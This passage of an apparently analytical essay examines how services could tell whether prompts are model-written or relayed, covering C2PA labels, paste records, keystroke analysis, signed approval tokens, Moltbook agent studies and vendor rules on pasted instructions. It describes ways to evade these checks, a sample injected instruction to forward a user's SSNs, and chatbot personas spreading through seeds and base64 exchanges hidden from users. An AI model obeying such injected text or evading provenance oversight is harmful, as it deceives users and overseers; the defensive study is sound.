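Plain text has no comments to hold a manifest, so C2PA encodes it in variation selectors. These invisible characters normally choose between versions of the character before them, such as the colour and black-and-white forms of an emoji. Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text* explains that this lets the manifest survive copying and pasting between systems that have no file to attach it to. The specification recommends this method only when no other is feasible.

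The label can be much longer than the text. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, so each can encode one byte. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which would add 64 invisible characters to `npm test`, an eight-character command. The rest of the manifest would add more.

The manifest also contains a hash of the text. If the programmer changes "rewrite" to "delete" in the billing prompt, the hash no longer matches, and a checker can tell that someone altered the text. A watermark would often survive that change, so it often wouldn't reveal the edit. But the hash also stops matching if someone corrects a spelling mistake or copies one paragraph from a longer labelled reply.

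Claude Code cleans pasted text in a way that would probably remove the label, so a service that does the same would have to read the label before cleaning. Retyping the text also removes the label.

The Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text* also objects that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors. Other software therefore has little reason to preserve these characters.

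Creating a valid manifest in a provider's name requires the provider's signing key, but anyone can delete a manifest, so a missing one is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### What software can observe when text arrives

Software can record how text arrives without changing the text. When the programmer types into a chat box in her browser, the page receives an event each time she presses or releases a key. When she pastes, the page receives a paste event along with the text. If she clicks a suggested prompt, the page's own code inserts it, so the chat company can record which suggestion she accepted. A program that sends a prompt through the API bypasses the page. The server's records show which account sent the prompt but not whether a person typed it into the program first.

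A desktop chat application can make much the same distinctions. A shell, the program that reads commands in a terminal, has less information. Many terminals put markers around pasted text so the shell can recognise it. Without these markers, a paste looks like very fast typing. A program that controls the terminal can also send characters that the shell can't distinguish from typed ones. When the user runs `npm test`, the shell passes npm the word "test" but no record of how it arrived.

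When a programmer copies a command from an assistant's reply, the page or terminal where she pastes it normally receives the text without the name of the site it came from. If she saves the command in her notes and copies it again the next day, even software that tracks the latest copy will record the notes as the source.

Pasting is only modest evidence that a prompt was relayed, since people also paste error messages and their own drafts. If users paste 80% of relayed prompts and 20% of all others, a paste is four times as likely for a relayed prompt, which is 2 bits of evidence. In the earlier example, finding the billing prompt in the same account's recent output log provided about 20 bits.

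### Tying a message to human input

Researchers have built systems that check whether a person is sending a message, though the aim was to stop malware. In *Not-a-Bot* (2009), Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues described a small program, the attester, that monitors the keyboard and mouse from outside the operating system, where malware can't easily tamper with it. Before sending an email, the mail program gives the attester a hash of the message. If someone has pressed a key or clicked the mouse recently enough, the attester signs the hash together with a number that prevents the signature from being reused. The receiving server checks the signature and can treat the email as less likely to be spam.

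Gummadi and colleagues tested this on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with records of spam and other attacks. They assumed malware would exploit the system as effectively as it could.

| Use | Automated traffic stopped or given lower priority | Human requests wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spam that had passed an ordinary filter | 92% | None |
| Requests meant to overload a website | 89% | None |
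| Fraudulent clicks on advertisements | 87% | None |

Most of the remaining risk comes from malware that waits for a real key press and uses it to get its own message signed. The attester limits this by signing at most about one message a second. Gummadi and colleagues also considered comparing recent keystrokes with the content of the message, but dropped the idea because people switch windows, delete words and paste over text. They decided against asking the user to confirm each message, because people who are asked too often start clicking OK automatically.

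In *Gyrus*, Jang, Chung and colleagues (2014) criticised this reliance on timing. A click may show that someone wants to send money through PayPal, but malware could still change a $2 transfer into a $2,000 one. Gyrus checks the content too. A protected part of the computer draws its own text boxes over the application's, so the user sees the text Gyrus has recorded. When the user clicks Send, Gyrus lets the message out only if it matches that text.

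Gyrus blocked every attack that Jang and colleagues tried, including email and messaging spam and malicious scripts in Gmail, Facebook and PayPal, and it let the users' own messages through. Jang and colleagues argue that it should rarely block a genuine message, since most applications offer only a few ways to perform the same action. Gyrus added an average of 39 milliseconds to each key press.

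Not-a-Bot and Gyrus would not help much with relayed text, because neither collects evidence about who wrote it. Not-a-Bot counts pressing the paste shortcut as human activity, and Gyrus deliberately supports copying and pasting. Both can provide good evidence that a person sent the billing prompt, and Gyrus can also show that the prompt's words were on her screen.

### Writing trackers

Grammarly Authorship comes closer to recording where text originated. It works in Google Docs and Microsoft Word and is mainly for students who want to prove they wrote an essay. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) lists its three main categories as "Typed by a Human", "Copied from a Source" and "Unknown".

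The software needs access to the browser's clipboard to fill in the source. Grammarly says this lets it distinguish text copied from ChatGPT or Claude from text copied from a site such as Wikipedia. An example in Grammarly's guide for instructors labels a passage as AI-generated, names ChatGPT as the source, and records that the user added 51 words and changed none. A service would want almost exactly this information about a pasted prompt.

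The record depends on how much of the user's activity the software can detect. The software labels text "Unknown" when it comes from a private browsing window or an application outside the browser. It also gives this label to text that Google's Gemini generates inside the document, because nobody typed or pasted it.

The categories can also mislead. Until late 2025, a user could paste in AI-generated text, run it through Grammarly's "Humanizer" tool and have the result labelled as typed by a human. Plagiarism Today confirmed that Grammarly had fixed this. In an informal test for the Tech & Learning article *Grammarly Authorship*, the software correctly identified both typed text and AI-generated text. Grammarly doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

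### When someone retypes the text

A user can evade a paste record by reading the model's text on one screen and typing it on another. Some researchers have tried to detect this from typing rhythm. One simple measure is δ, the standard deviation of the gaps between key presses divided by their average length. People type unevenly, so their δ is higher than that of simple automated typing.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, found that this measure, δ, can recognise simple automation but not copying by hand. It averaged 0.987 in 13,000 sessions of people writing essays and 0.991 in 34 sessions of people retyping essays written by a language model. All 34 retyping sessions passed as human at a threshold of 0.269, which had perfectly separated human typing from simulated automatic input. Programs that imitated human timing also fooled five trained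 classifiers at least 99.8% of the time.

A better test might compare the typing rhythm with the words typed. People tend to pause before a difficult phrase when composing it, but have less reason to when copying it. Condrey's *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) reports correlations between complexity and pauses of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. These ranges come from different datasets, so differences between the people or tasks may explain part of the gap. A classifier using seven typing features achieved an AUROC of 0.83 against copying and several kinds of forgery.

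That is far from accurate enough to judge individual prompts. Condrey expects very reliable statistical results for documents of more than 1,500 words, but the billing prompt has only 14. The method could also misjudge people who write in a second language, have motor impairments or use screen readers. Someone who puts a model's suggestion into their own words is composing, so their typing should look like composition.

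### Signed records of human approval

Recent proposals for AI agents include records of who authorised an action. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed token that identifies a person, the task they approved and the session it belongs to. Each time an agent passes on the task, the software adds an entry and signs it together with all the earlier ones, so changing or removing an old entry invalidates the signatures that follow. Citing a survey of 30 deployed agent systems, Dalugoda says that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

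If the programmer pastes the billing prompt and approves the review, the token can prove that she authorised it. But the field for her intention accepts free text, so it may just contain the assistant's wording. A malicious instruction can also make a genuine agent add an entry with a misleading summary, as Dalugoda acknowledges, and the signature on that entry would still be valid.

Keeping the signing key in special hardware doesn't solve this problem. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that once a signing session is open, the hardware can't distinguish a request the user intended from one that came from malicious text the agent read. Their design asks a person about any action that nobody has approved in advance. In a small test with three models, their full set of protections reduced the success rate of such attacks from 18.1%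 to zero.

Frequent questions cause the fatigue that worried Gummadi and colleagues. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a design that nobody has fully built yet, lists the same risk. It also notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) comes closer to tracing the words themselves. It specifies a system that tags everything an agent can read, including the clipboard, with its channel, its device, and the person or program responsible for it. Text made from several sources inherits all their tags, so if an agent combines a typed instruction with a pasted paragraph, the new prompt carries the tags of both. The paper reports no measurements, and a clipboard tag would give little information about text that came from a program the system doesn't monitor.

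### One pasted command in each design

Suppose the programmer copies `npm install --save-dev jest` from an assistant's reply in her browser and pastes it into a coding assistant on the same computer. The table shows how each design might work if it were adapted to this case.

| Design | What the record could show | Who could falsify or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent message tag | Nothing, unless she copied the tag too | Anyone who can write text that looks like a tag |
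| C2PA label | Which provider signed the text, if the label survived | Anyone could remove it, but forging it takes the signing key |
| Paste record | That she pasted the command | The user, by retyping it, or software that controls her browser |
| Not-a-Bot | That someone used the keyboard or mouse just before sending | Malware that waits for a real key press |
| Gyrus | That the command was on her screen when she sent it | Someone who controls the protected part of the computer |
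| Writing tracker | That she copied it from the assistant's website | The user, by retyping it or copying it through another application |
| HDP token | That she authorised the task | Whoever holds the signing key, or an agent that records a misleading summary |

Users' ability to falsify the record matters more for some purposes than for others. A student accused of cheating has a reason to hide a paste, but a programmer installing a testing tool usually doesn't. A company that only wants to estimate how often people follow its model's suggestions could learn a lot from users who don't try to hide that they follow them.

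Text from an agent that operates the user's computer is harder to trace, because the agent can paste text or press keys itself. Browsers mark events generated by a web page's own scripts as untrusted, but Condrey notes that software at the operating-system level can get around this. The coding assistant could then record an agent's command as typed by a person. Not-a-Bot and Gyrus protect better against this because they monitor the physical keyboard and mouse from outside the operating system.

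### The surveillance objection

Software can trace the install command back to the assistant's website only if it monitors what the programmer copies. The same access could expose passwords, private messages or an employer's documents. A full typing record would also include sentences she deleted because she didn't want anyone to read them.

Grammarly advertises that its writing tracker, Authorship, records writing activity across browser tabs and lets instructors replay an assignment from start to finish. The *Authorship* page says that users decide when to share a report and that the company doesn't send it to professors automatically. That protects someone who volunteers for tracking much more than a student whose professor requires the report. Condrey also raises the imbalance of power between schools and students.

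Typing rhythm is especially sensitive because it can help identify a person. Condrey proposes rounding the times to 5 milliseconds, which should blur the fine differences between typists while preserving the longer pauses people make while composing. The estimates of the privacy gained are projections, not measurements. Signed records also raise privacy problems. Dalugoda warns that HDP tokens may count as personal data under the GDPR, and *Agent Authenticator* notes that hardware signatures can let different services recognise the same device. Gummadi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using anonymous signatures and hiding the exact timing of key presses for web requests.

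The least intrusive records are also some of the most reliable. A chat company already knows when a user accepts one of its suggested prompts or when its own scheduler sends a prompt. Storing that fact with the message identifies these two routes almost perfectly and reveals nothing new about the user. Recording that a user pasted a prompt reveals slightly more. Analyzing typing rhythm requires far more personal data and would probably still be unreliable for a 14-word prompt.

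Clipboard tracking is harder to judge. It is intrusive, but it could catch text that moves between companies, where watermarks and output logs usually fail. An application could reduce the intrusion by comparing pasted text with recent model replies on the user's computer and sending the service only a yes or no. The service would then have to trust software that the user controls.

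## Observations of people and agents relaying model-written prompts

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have clipboard records or a provider's logs, so they must usually infer from public posts who wrote a prompt and who passed it on.

### Prompts that recreate a chatbot persona

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes Reddit users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Many then posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Some also made "spores", longer files that define a particular persona so that it can reappear in a new session or on another company's model.

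Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with a seed they had come across. She tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a similar persona.

Lopez told a reader that she had recorded 115 cases and had more to add. She guessed the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. These figures can't show how common the behaviour is among chatbot users, because she looked in communities devoted to it and saw only people who post in public.

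The posts also rarely include the conversations that led to them, so readers can't easily tell whether the chatbot proposed a seed or the user asked for one. One reader wanted to see full message histories for this reason. Another argued that the impetus comes from the human and that the chatbot only amplifies the user's ideas.

Readers also disputed the word "parasitic". One replied that people who believe a persona is sentient and needs help are showing "misguided altruism", whereas a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer. Lopez answered that a willing host can still have a parasite, and that she uses the word only when the user is harmed. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, calls the discussion so far fairly descriptive and asks what the parasite view would predict. In both the altruism and parasite views, people paste model-written text, but the views differ on how much of the initiative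 is theirs.

In some cases the person contributes almost nothing. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users who reply to each other with text copied from their chatbots, so the chatbots converse. It quotes one user: "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Lopez found an exchange that had switched to base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. She presumes the users no longer knew what the messages said. A person still started every model call, but probably couldn't have objected to anything in the messages.

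A search of the user's own conversations would miss a seed copied from Reddit, and a clipboard tracker would give Reddit as its source.

### Timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. An agent's owner can also, at any time, tell it to post. An account name shows which agent posted but not whose idea the post was, and the same is true of the sender tags on messages between agents.

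Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. The method measures the gaps between an agent's posts and computes

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

CoV stands for coefficient of variation, the ratio that Condrey tested on key presses. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li reasoned that a person who steps in at odd moments would raise the CoV.

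The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Li excluded the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts and classified the remaining 9,838.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Running by itself | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Li also traced six topics that attracted attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None began with a clearly regular agent, and Li concluded that people had driven most of them.

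But an agent can post irregularly without human involvement, because the heartbeat only schedules checks of the site and the agent may decide not to post after a check. If it checks at perfectly regular times and posts after each check with probability p, its CoV is √(1 − p). The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts after more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that posts after a quarter of them has a CoV of 0.87, which Li would call unclear.

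Technical problems with an agent's host computer can also make the agent's timing irregular, as Li acknowledges. Suppose an agent makes seven posts four hours apart, except for one 28-hour gap when its owner's laptop is off. Its CoV is about 1.1, so Li's method would count it as influenced by a person.

People can also change an agent's timing without choosing what it posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes. They manually restarted sessions that hit rate limits or ran short of server resources, sometimes at a different frequency.

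The opposite mistake is also possible. If an agent posts every four hours and its owner orders one extra post an hour after a scheduled one, the gaps between posts might be 4, 1, 3 and 4 hours. The CoV is then about 0.4, so Li's method would classify the agent as running by itself, although a person ordered one of its five posts.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of a 40-day period. They classified 99 as irregular, with a CoV of at least 0.7. Yet these agents were plainly automated. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 12 milliseconds. Irregular timing is therefore poor evidence of a person. The result doesn't directly refute Li's percentages, because the study counted comments, which Li excluded on the grounds that agents often write them in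 response to others.

Li's main check on the method used a shutdown of Moltbook. A security breach took the site offline on 31 January, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned on 3 February. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that people were directing them. But this contradicts Li's claim elsewhere that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no reconnecting. The overall figure of 36.9% also differs from the 54.8% in the main results.

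The shutdown may explain the result. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would have one gap of at least 68 hours, which alone would push its CoV above 1. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing this one. Agents that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so many of them would look irregular regardless of who was directing them.

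Li acknowledges that the study included no agents whose human involvement was known for certain, and warns that the work, completed in under three weeks, may still contain errors. Researchers could test the method properly by running agents themselves and recording every time a person stepped in.

Even perfect timing data would not show where a post's content came from. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts on schedule may still be following its owner closely. The site also supplies instructions. Li found that posts about "my human" echoed a topic suggested in Moltbook's files, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice until the site made it a step in their checklist.

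Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, examined three agents and argues that their machine signatures rule out human puppeteering. Even if nobody was operating the agents by hand, somebody could still have written the instruction they were following. To trace the idea, researchers would need to know what each agent had read before posting, as METR largely did in the Hugging Face investigation. Some Moltbook studies can't be sure that the accounts belong to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says that it did not independently check this.

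### Detectors that need no key

Researchers can also look for model-written prompts in public records by testing the wording, without a watermark. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced EchoPrompt, a detector that does this with two versions of the same language model: a base model that has only learned to continue text, and a version later trained to follow instructions.

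The detector puts a fixed introduction in front of the text, telling the second model that it is an AI assistant and that "Below is the content you generated in response to a user's request". It then measures how probable that model finds each token, compared with the base model reading the text without the introduction:

score = average of [log P(token, tuned model with introduction) − log P(token, base model)]

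Each probability also depends on the preceding tokens. Subtracting the base model's value reduces the effect of phrases that are common in anyone's writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector classifies the text as model-written.

In an example with invented probabilities, EchoPrompt scores "Review the billing module", skipping the first token, "Review". The tuned model gives "the", "billing" and "module" probabilities of 60%, 2% and 30%, and the base model gives them 50%, 1% and 20%. The score is the average difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.43. A text that the introduction made no more likely would score close to zero or below.

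EchoPrompt detected an average of 82% of model-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate on three public collections of human and model-written text, compared with 73% for the best earlier method of this type. Unlike a watermark detector, EchoPrompt needs no cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text, and it can work on unwatermarked text from open models.

But EchoPrompt has no key to guarantee its false-positive rate. With a watermark, human text written without sight of the model's output matches the key only by chance. EchoPrompt's threshold depends on examples of human writing, and tidy, formal prompts written by people may score higher than those examples. Its tests used general writing, so the 82% and 1% figures may both be wrong for chatbot prompts.

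Detectors of this kind are also of little use for identifying which model wrote a text. A classifier can be trained for this, but rewording makes the task much harder. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained one to recognise which of seven models had written passages about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, but 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them.

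### How common are model-written prompts?

There doesn't seem to be a sound estimate of how many prompts in public chat records are model-written, or a survey establishing how often people have one model write prompts for another. Running a keyless detector over a collection such as WildChat would produce an estimate, but it would include the detector's errors.

Suppose a researcher believes that a detector catches 82% of model-written prompts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If the detector flags a share r of the collection, the usual correction estimates the model-written share as (r − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01). The table shows what happens to this estimate when those two rates are wrong for prompts.

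| True share written by a model | Detector's real detection rate on prompts | Detector's real false-positive rate on prompts | Share flagged | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 0% | Any | 3% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

All three collections give an estimate of around 2%, although one contains no model-written prompts and 5% of the prompts in another are model-written. A larger collection doesn't correct the estimate, because it only makes the measurement of the flagged share more precise.

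Errors of this size are realistic. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) took a widely used method for estimating the share of model-written text and trained it on scientific abstracts from 2010. The method estimated that models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was almost certainly close to zero. Scientists' writing had changed over the decade, and the method attributed part of that change to models.

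Detectors can also make the opposite error and miss text from new models. In the same study, the commercial detector Pangram was nearly perfect on older models but classed only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as written or assisted by AI.

The main obstacle to detecting model-written prompts may be getting reliable human-written examples for comparison, rather than the prompts' short length. Ren and colleagues found that a classifier could separate human and model-written text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, if its training examples closely matched the texts it would judge. Researchers can get reliable human-written abstracts from before 2022, but hardly anyone was writing prompts for chatbots then, so they would probably have to watch people write new ones.

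Ren and colleagues partly solve the problem of changing text by retraining the detector on the unlabelled batch it has to judge. This works because texts from the same model tend to resemble each other. Their method caught 93.3% of text that a model had rewritten to evade detection, while Pangram caught 27.0%. Prompts could be harder, because many people paste the same human-written templates, so human-written prompts can also resemble each other.

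Even an accurate count of model-written prompts would include translated requests and model-written documents that someone pasted in to have summarised. For suggested prompts, a chat company could improve on this count by publishing how often users send a suggestion unchanged and how often they edit it first. It may already have the records to do this.

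## Whether provenance can show that a request is independent

A request is independent if the person would have made it even if the model's earlier output had been different. If a chat company published how often its users send a suggested prompt unchanged, the figure would still include people who were about to ask for the same thing anyway.

### The counterfactual test

In the billing example, suppose the assistant had fixed the bug and ended its reply there. If the programmer would still have asked for a review of rounding errors, her request is independent, even if she made it by pasting the prompt the assistant wrote. If she would not have asked, the request is dependent.

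"This request" has to mean any request with the same substance, since she would be very unlikely to choose the assistant's exact 14 words on her own. The test also needs a time limit. She might have asked for the review a month later, after a customer complained, but that doesn't make today's request independent. Often the test can give only a probability that the request is independent.

The test also flags requests that nobody would call relayed. The programmer who disputed the assistant's claim about invoice totals would never have asked her question without that claim. Such requests may be common. In a laboratory study described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants were more likely to write a follow-up question when they disagreed with the model's answer.

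Imagining a different suggestion, rather than none, helps separate relaying from disagreement. If the assistant had proposed a review of date formats, someone who does whatever it proposes would have asked for that, while someone with her own plan would still have asked about rounding errors. This version also better fits the worry about oracles, which is that a system could choose its own next question.

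Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, addresses the related question of when reliance on Claude is acceptable. Its standard is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. A programmer who had never thought about rounding errors may be glad that the assistant raised them, so her request can meet this standard and still be dependent. Endorsement seems the better test of whether an assistant is serving its user. But a system that is good at manipulating people might also get their endorsement, so endorsement can't replace the counterfactual test in an oracle design.

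### Four cases

The table applies the test to four ways that model-written text or ideas can reach a model or a terminal.

| Case | Is the request independent? | Watermark | Output log | Input record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer has a model word her own request, then pastes it | Yes | Present, and detectable if the text is long enough | A match, with her original request just before it | Pasted |
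| She retypes a model's suggestion, which was new to her, in her own words | No | Almost certainly absent | Perhaps a weak match | Typed |
| She pastes a model's command after checking it | Only if she would have run it anyway | Too little text to detect | A match, but weak evidence if the command is common | Pasted |
| A script sends one model's output to another model | No person chose the content | Present, and detectable if the text is long enough | A match, if the provider has the first model's output | Sent by a program |

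In the first two cases, a watermark is misleading about where the request came from, because it appears on the programmer's own request but not on the assistant's idea. Better detection can't fix this, because the detector would be right about who chose the words in both cases.

In the third case, checking the command doesn't make it independent. Even if the programmer confirms that `npm install --save-dev jest` installs the package she wants, she may have learned about Jest from the assistant. For safety, though, the check may matter more than where the idea came from, and none of these measures records it. Software could record that she waited ten seconds between pasting the command and pressing Enter, but the delay wouldn't show that she had checked the command.

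In the fourth case, a script makes the call without a person involved at that moment, although somebody set it up. If the script sends a fixed prompt that its owner wrote in March, the owner made an independent request in March. If it forwards whatever the first model writes, each request depends on that model's output. A record that a program sent the text is useful, but the provider also has to know whether the program sends a fixed prompt or forwards model output.

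### How little a watermark says about relaying

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts of about 200 tokens each, of which 500 are model suggestions that people pasted unchanged, 2,000 are people's own requests worded by a model, and 7,500 are in people's own words. The service's watermark detector catches 80% of marked prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, roughly the rates Desmarais gives for OpenAI's textGrain watermark on 200-token English answers.

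The detector flags 400 of the suggestions, 1,600 of the requests that a model worded, and 75 of the prompts people wrote themselves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged prompt is relayed is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.01) = 0.19

So about four in five flagged prompts are not relayed. In the next table, the share of pasted suggestions stays at 5%, and the number of people who use a model to word their own requests varies.

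| Share of prompts that are people's own requests, worded by a model | Share of flagged prompts that are relayed | The same share with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 100% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |

Even a perfect detector of model-written text does little to identify relayed prompts once this kind of drafting is common. When such drafting accounts for 20% of prompts, the detector is 4.75 times as likely to flag a relayed prompt as any other, which is 2.2 bits of evidence. A longer prompt can provide much more evidence that a model chose the words, but it can't raise the evidence of relaying above 2.2 bits.

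Some of the pasted requests will also be independent, because the user would have made them anyway. If that is true of 40% of them, only 240 of the 2,075 flagged prompts, or 12%, are dependent. If half of the 500 users had retyped their suggestion instead of pasting it, the detector would have caught only about 200 of the relayed requests.

An output log would help more than a better detector. Suppose the provider's own models wrote all the marked prompts, and the provider looks up every flagged prompt in its log. If the stored conversations let it set aside 90% of people's own requests and all 75 prompts flagged by chance, 560 prompts remain, of which 400 (71%) are relayed. Some of those 400 users would have asked anyway.

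Nobody has reliable figures to put in place of these invented ones, because the share of prompts that models write is unknown.

### Evidence about what people would have asked

An output log can show that the assistant suggested a review before the programmer asked for one. That is a good reason to suspect the suggestion prompted the request, but the order would be the same if she had already been planning the review. The log is more decisive if she asked first, because her request can't have depended on a suggestion that hadn't yet appeared.

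An experiment can estimate how many requests for the review depend on the assistant's suggestion, which the log can't show. The provider would choose at random which conversations include the suggestion, then count the users in each group who ask for the review. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 users ask when the assistant suggests it, and 120 out of 1,000 ask when it doesn't. The log alone can't rule out that all 300 requests were relayed. The comparison suggests that at most about 120 of those 300 users would have asked anyway, so at least about 180 of the requests, or 60%, depended on the suggestion. The share would be higher if the suggestion also discouraged some users who would otherwise have asked.

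An experiment that withholds a suggestion has to remove the idea from the reply as well as the button that offers it. The provider also has to count requests by their meaning, or it will miss people who type the suggestion instead of clicking the button. Showing half the users a suggestion about date formats would test whether people follow whatever the assistant suggests.

The result is an average for a group, so it doesn't identify which 180 users were following the suggestion. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a way to make these averages more specific. Researchers randomise a single message partway through a conversation and estimate how its effect differs between types of conversation. A suggestion about rounding errors might have almost no effect on users who had already complained about wrong totals, but a large effect on everyone else. The provider could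 then give a better probability for each request, though only for the kinds of conversation in which it had randomised the message.

A brief literature search found no trial that randomly withheld suggestions and measured what people then asked for in their own work. Chat companies may have run such tests privately, since comparing two versions of a feature is ordinary product development.

The closest evidence from conversation records is much weaker. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines what users write after a model asks a curious question. Compared with similar points in other conversations, users' next messages were longer and contained more questions, although users were slightly less likely to ask any follow-up question. The paper describes these results as adjusted associations, not causal effects, and the estimates varied between datasets. Models may ask more curious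 questions in conversations where users are already writing longer messages and asking more questions.

### Asking the person

A service could also ask users where their request came from, but people forget quickly. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic in the ocean and then write a sentence about each. The participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and tried to recall whether each idea had been their own.

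| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The participant | 92% |
| The chatbot | The participant | 38% |
| The participant | The chatbot | 64% |
| The chatbot | The chatbot | 79% |

The second row resembles retyping a suggestion, and participants did worse than chance on it. The third resembles having a model word one's own request. If a survey included 100 people from each group, about 74 would credit the chatbot with the idea, and 36 of those 74 would be wrong. People therefore have the most trouble with the same two cases that a watermark gets wrong.

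Each participant in the experiment worked through 40 short ideas, so people may remember requests from their own jobs better. Asking users at the time they send the prompt, instead of a week later, should also help a lot. But even someone who remembers perfectly that the assistant suggested the review may not know whether she would have thought of it herself.

### How published rules treat pasted instructions

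AI companies have published rules for how their models should treat text from different sources. These rules depend mostly on the text's role in the conversation and much less on who or what wrote it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. A user's ordinary text has user-level authority, while the assistant's earlier messages, tool outputs, and anything in quotation marks have none unless someone with authority delegates it. So the assistant's suggestion of the billing review has no authority at first, but it gains user-level authority when the programmer pastes it into a new chat without quotation marks.

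An exception covers text that the user may not have read closely. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The last line of the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should write the email and ask about the last line. More generally, when the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences. This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, and the list of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention quoted or pasted text.

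Anthropic likewise tells Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email or document as information, not as commands. But when one Claude directs others, it counts as their operator or user, so its model-written prompts carry authority. The other Claudes' replies count only as information, yet a watermark would look the same on the prompts and the replies.

These statements describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully follow the rules, and that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

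### Refuse, confirm or record

A service that detects model-written input could refuse it. The case for refusal is strongest for a strict oracle, because a user can defeat its overnight reset by pasting in yesterday's answer. But refusing marked text would stop a pasted suggestion only until the user retyped it. In the invented example above, it would also turn away 1,675 prompts that nobody had relayed, while stopping 400 that someone had relayed. The oracle's operators could do better by taking questions only from people who haven't seen its earlier answers. Those people couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is a serious drawback, but their requests would be independent of the earlier answers unless someone told them what the oracle had written.

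For ordinary chatbots, refusal would also conflict with OpenAI's default that a model should refuse a request only when a rule or an instruction with higher authority requires it.

Asking for confirmation is less drastic, and it works best when the question is about the action. A message such as "This will delete 12 functions. Go ahead?" could alert a programmer who pasted a prompt without noticing the word "delete". Her answer shows what she wants now, but it doesn't show whether the request was independent. What she wants now may be all the service needs to know.

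A watermark is a poor way to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 prompts would lead to something costly or hard to undo, and the detector flags them at the same rate as the others. Asking about every flagged prompt would take 2,075 questions, but only about 42 would concern those 200 prompts, and the other 158 would go ahead unchecked. Asking about just the 200 would take about a tenth as many questions and miss none, if the service can reliably recognise them. Asking less often also makes users less likely to get into the habit of confirming everything, a risk OpenAI warns about.

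The service could instead just record what it knows. OpenAI already wants the limits that a user sets for an agent, such as which tools it may use and how much it may spend, stored in a form that the platform can audit. A note that the user accepted a suggested prompt with one key would fit beside them. Investigators could consult the note after an accident, and researchers could use many such notes in the experiment described above. But recording doesn't prevent harm at the time. It could also mislead an employer who takes "model-written" to mean that the idea wasn't the user's, so the note should describe only what the software observed, not what the user intended.

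### The burden on people who write with AI help

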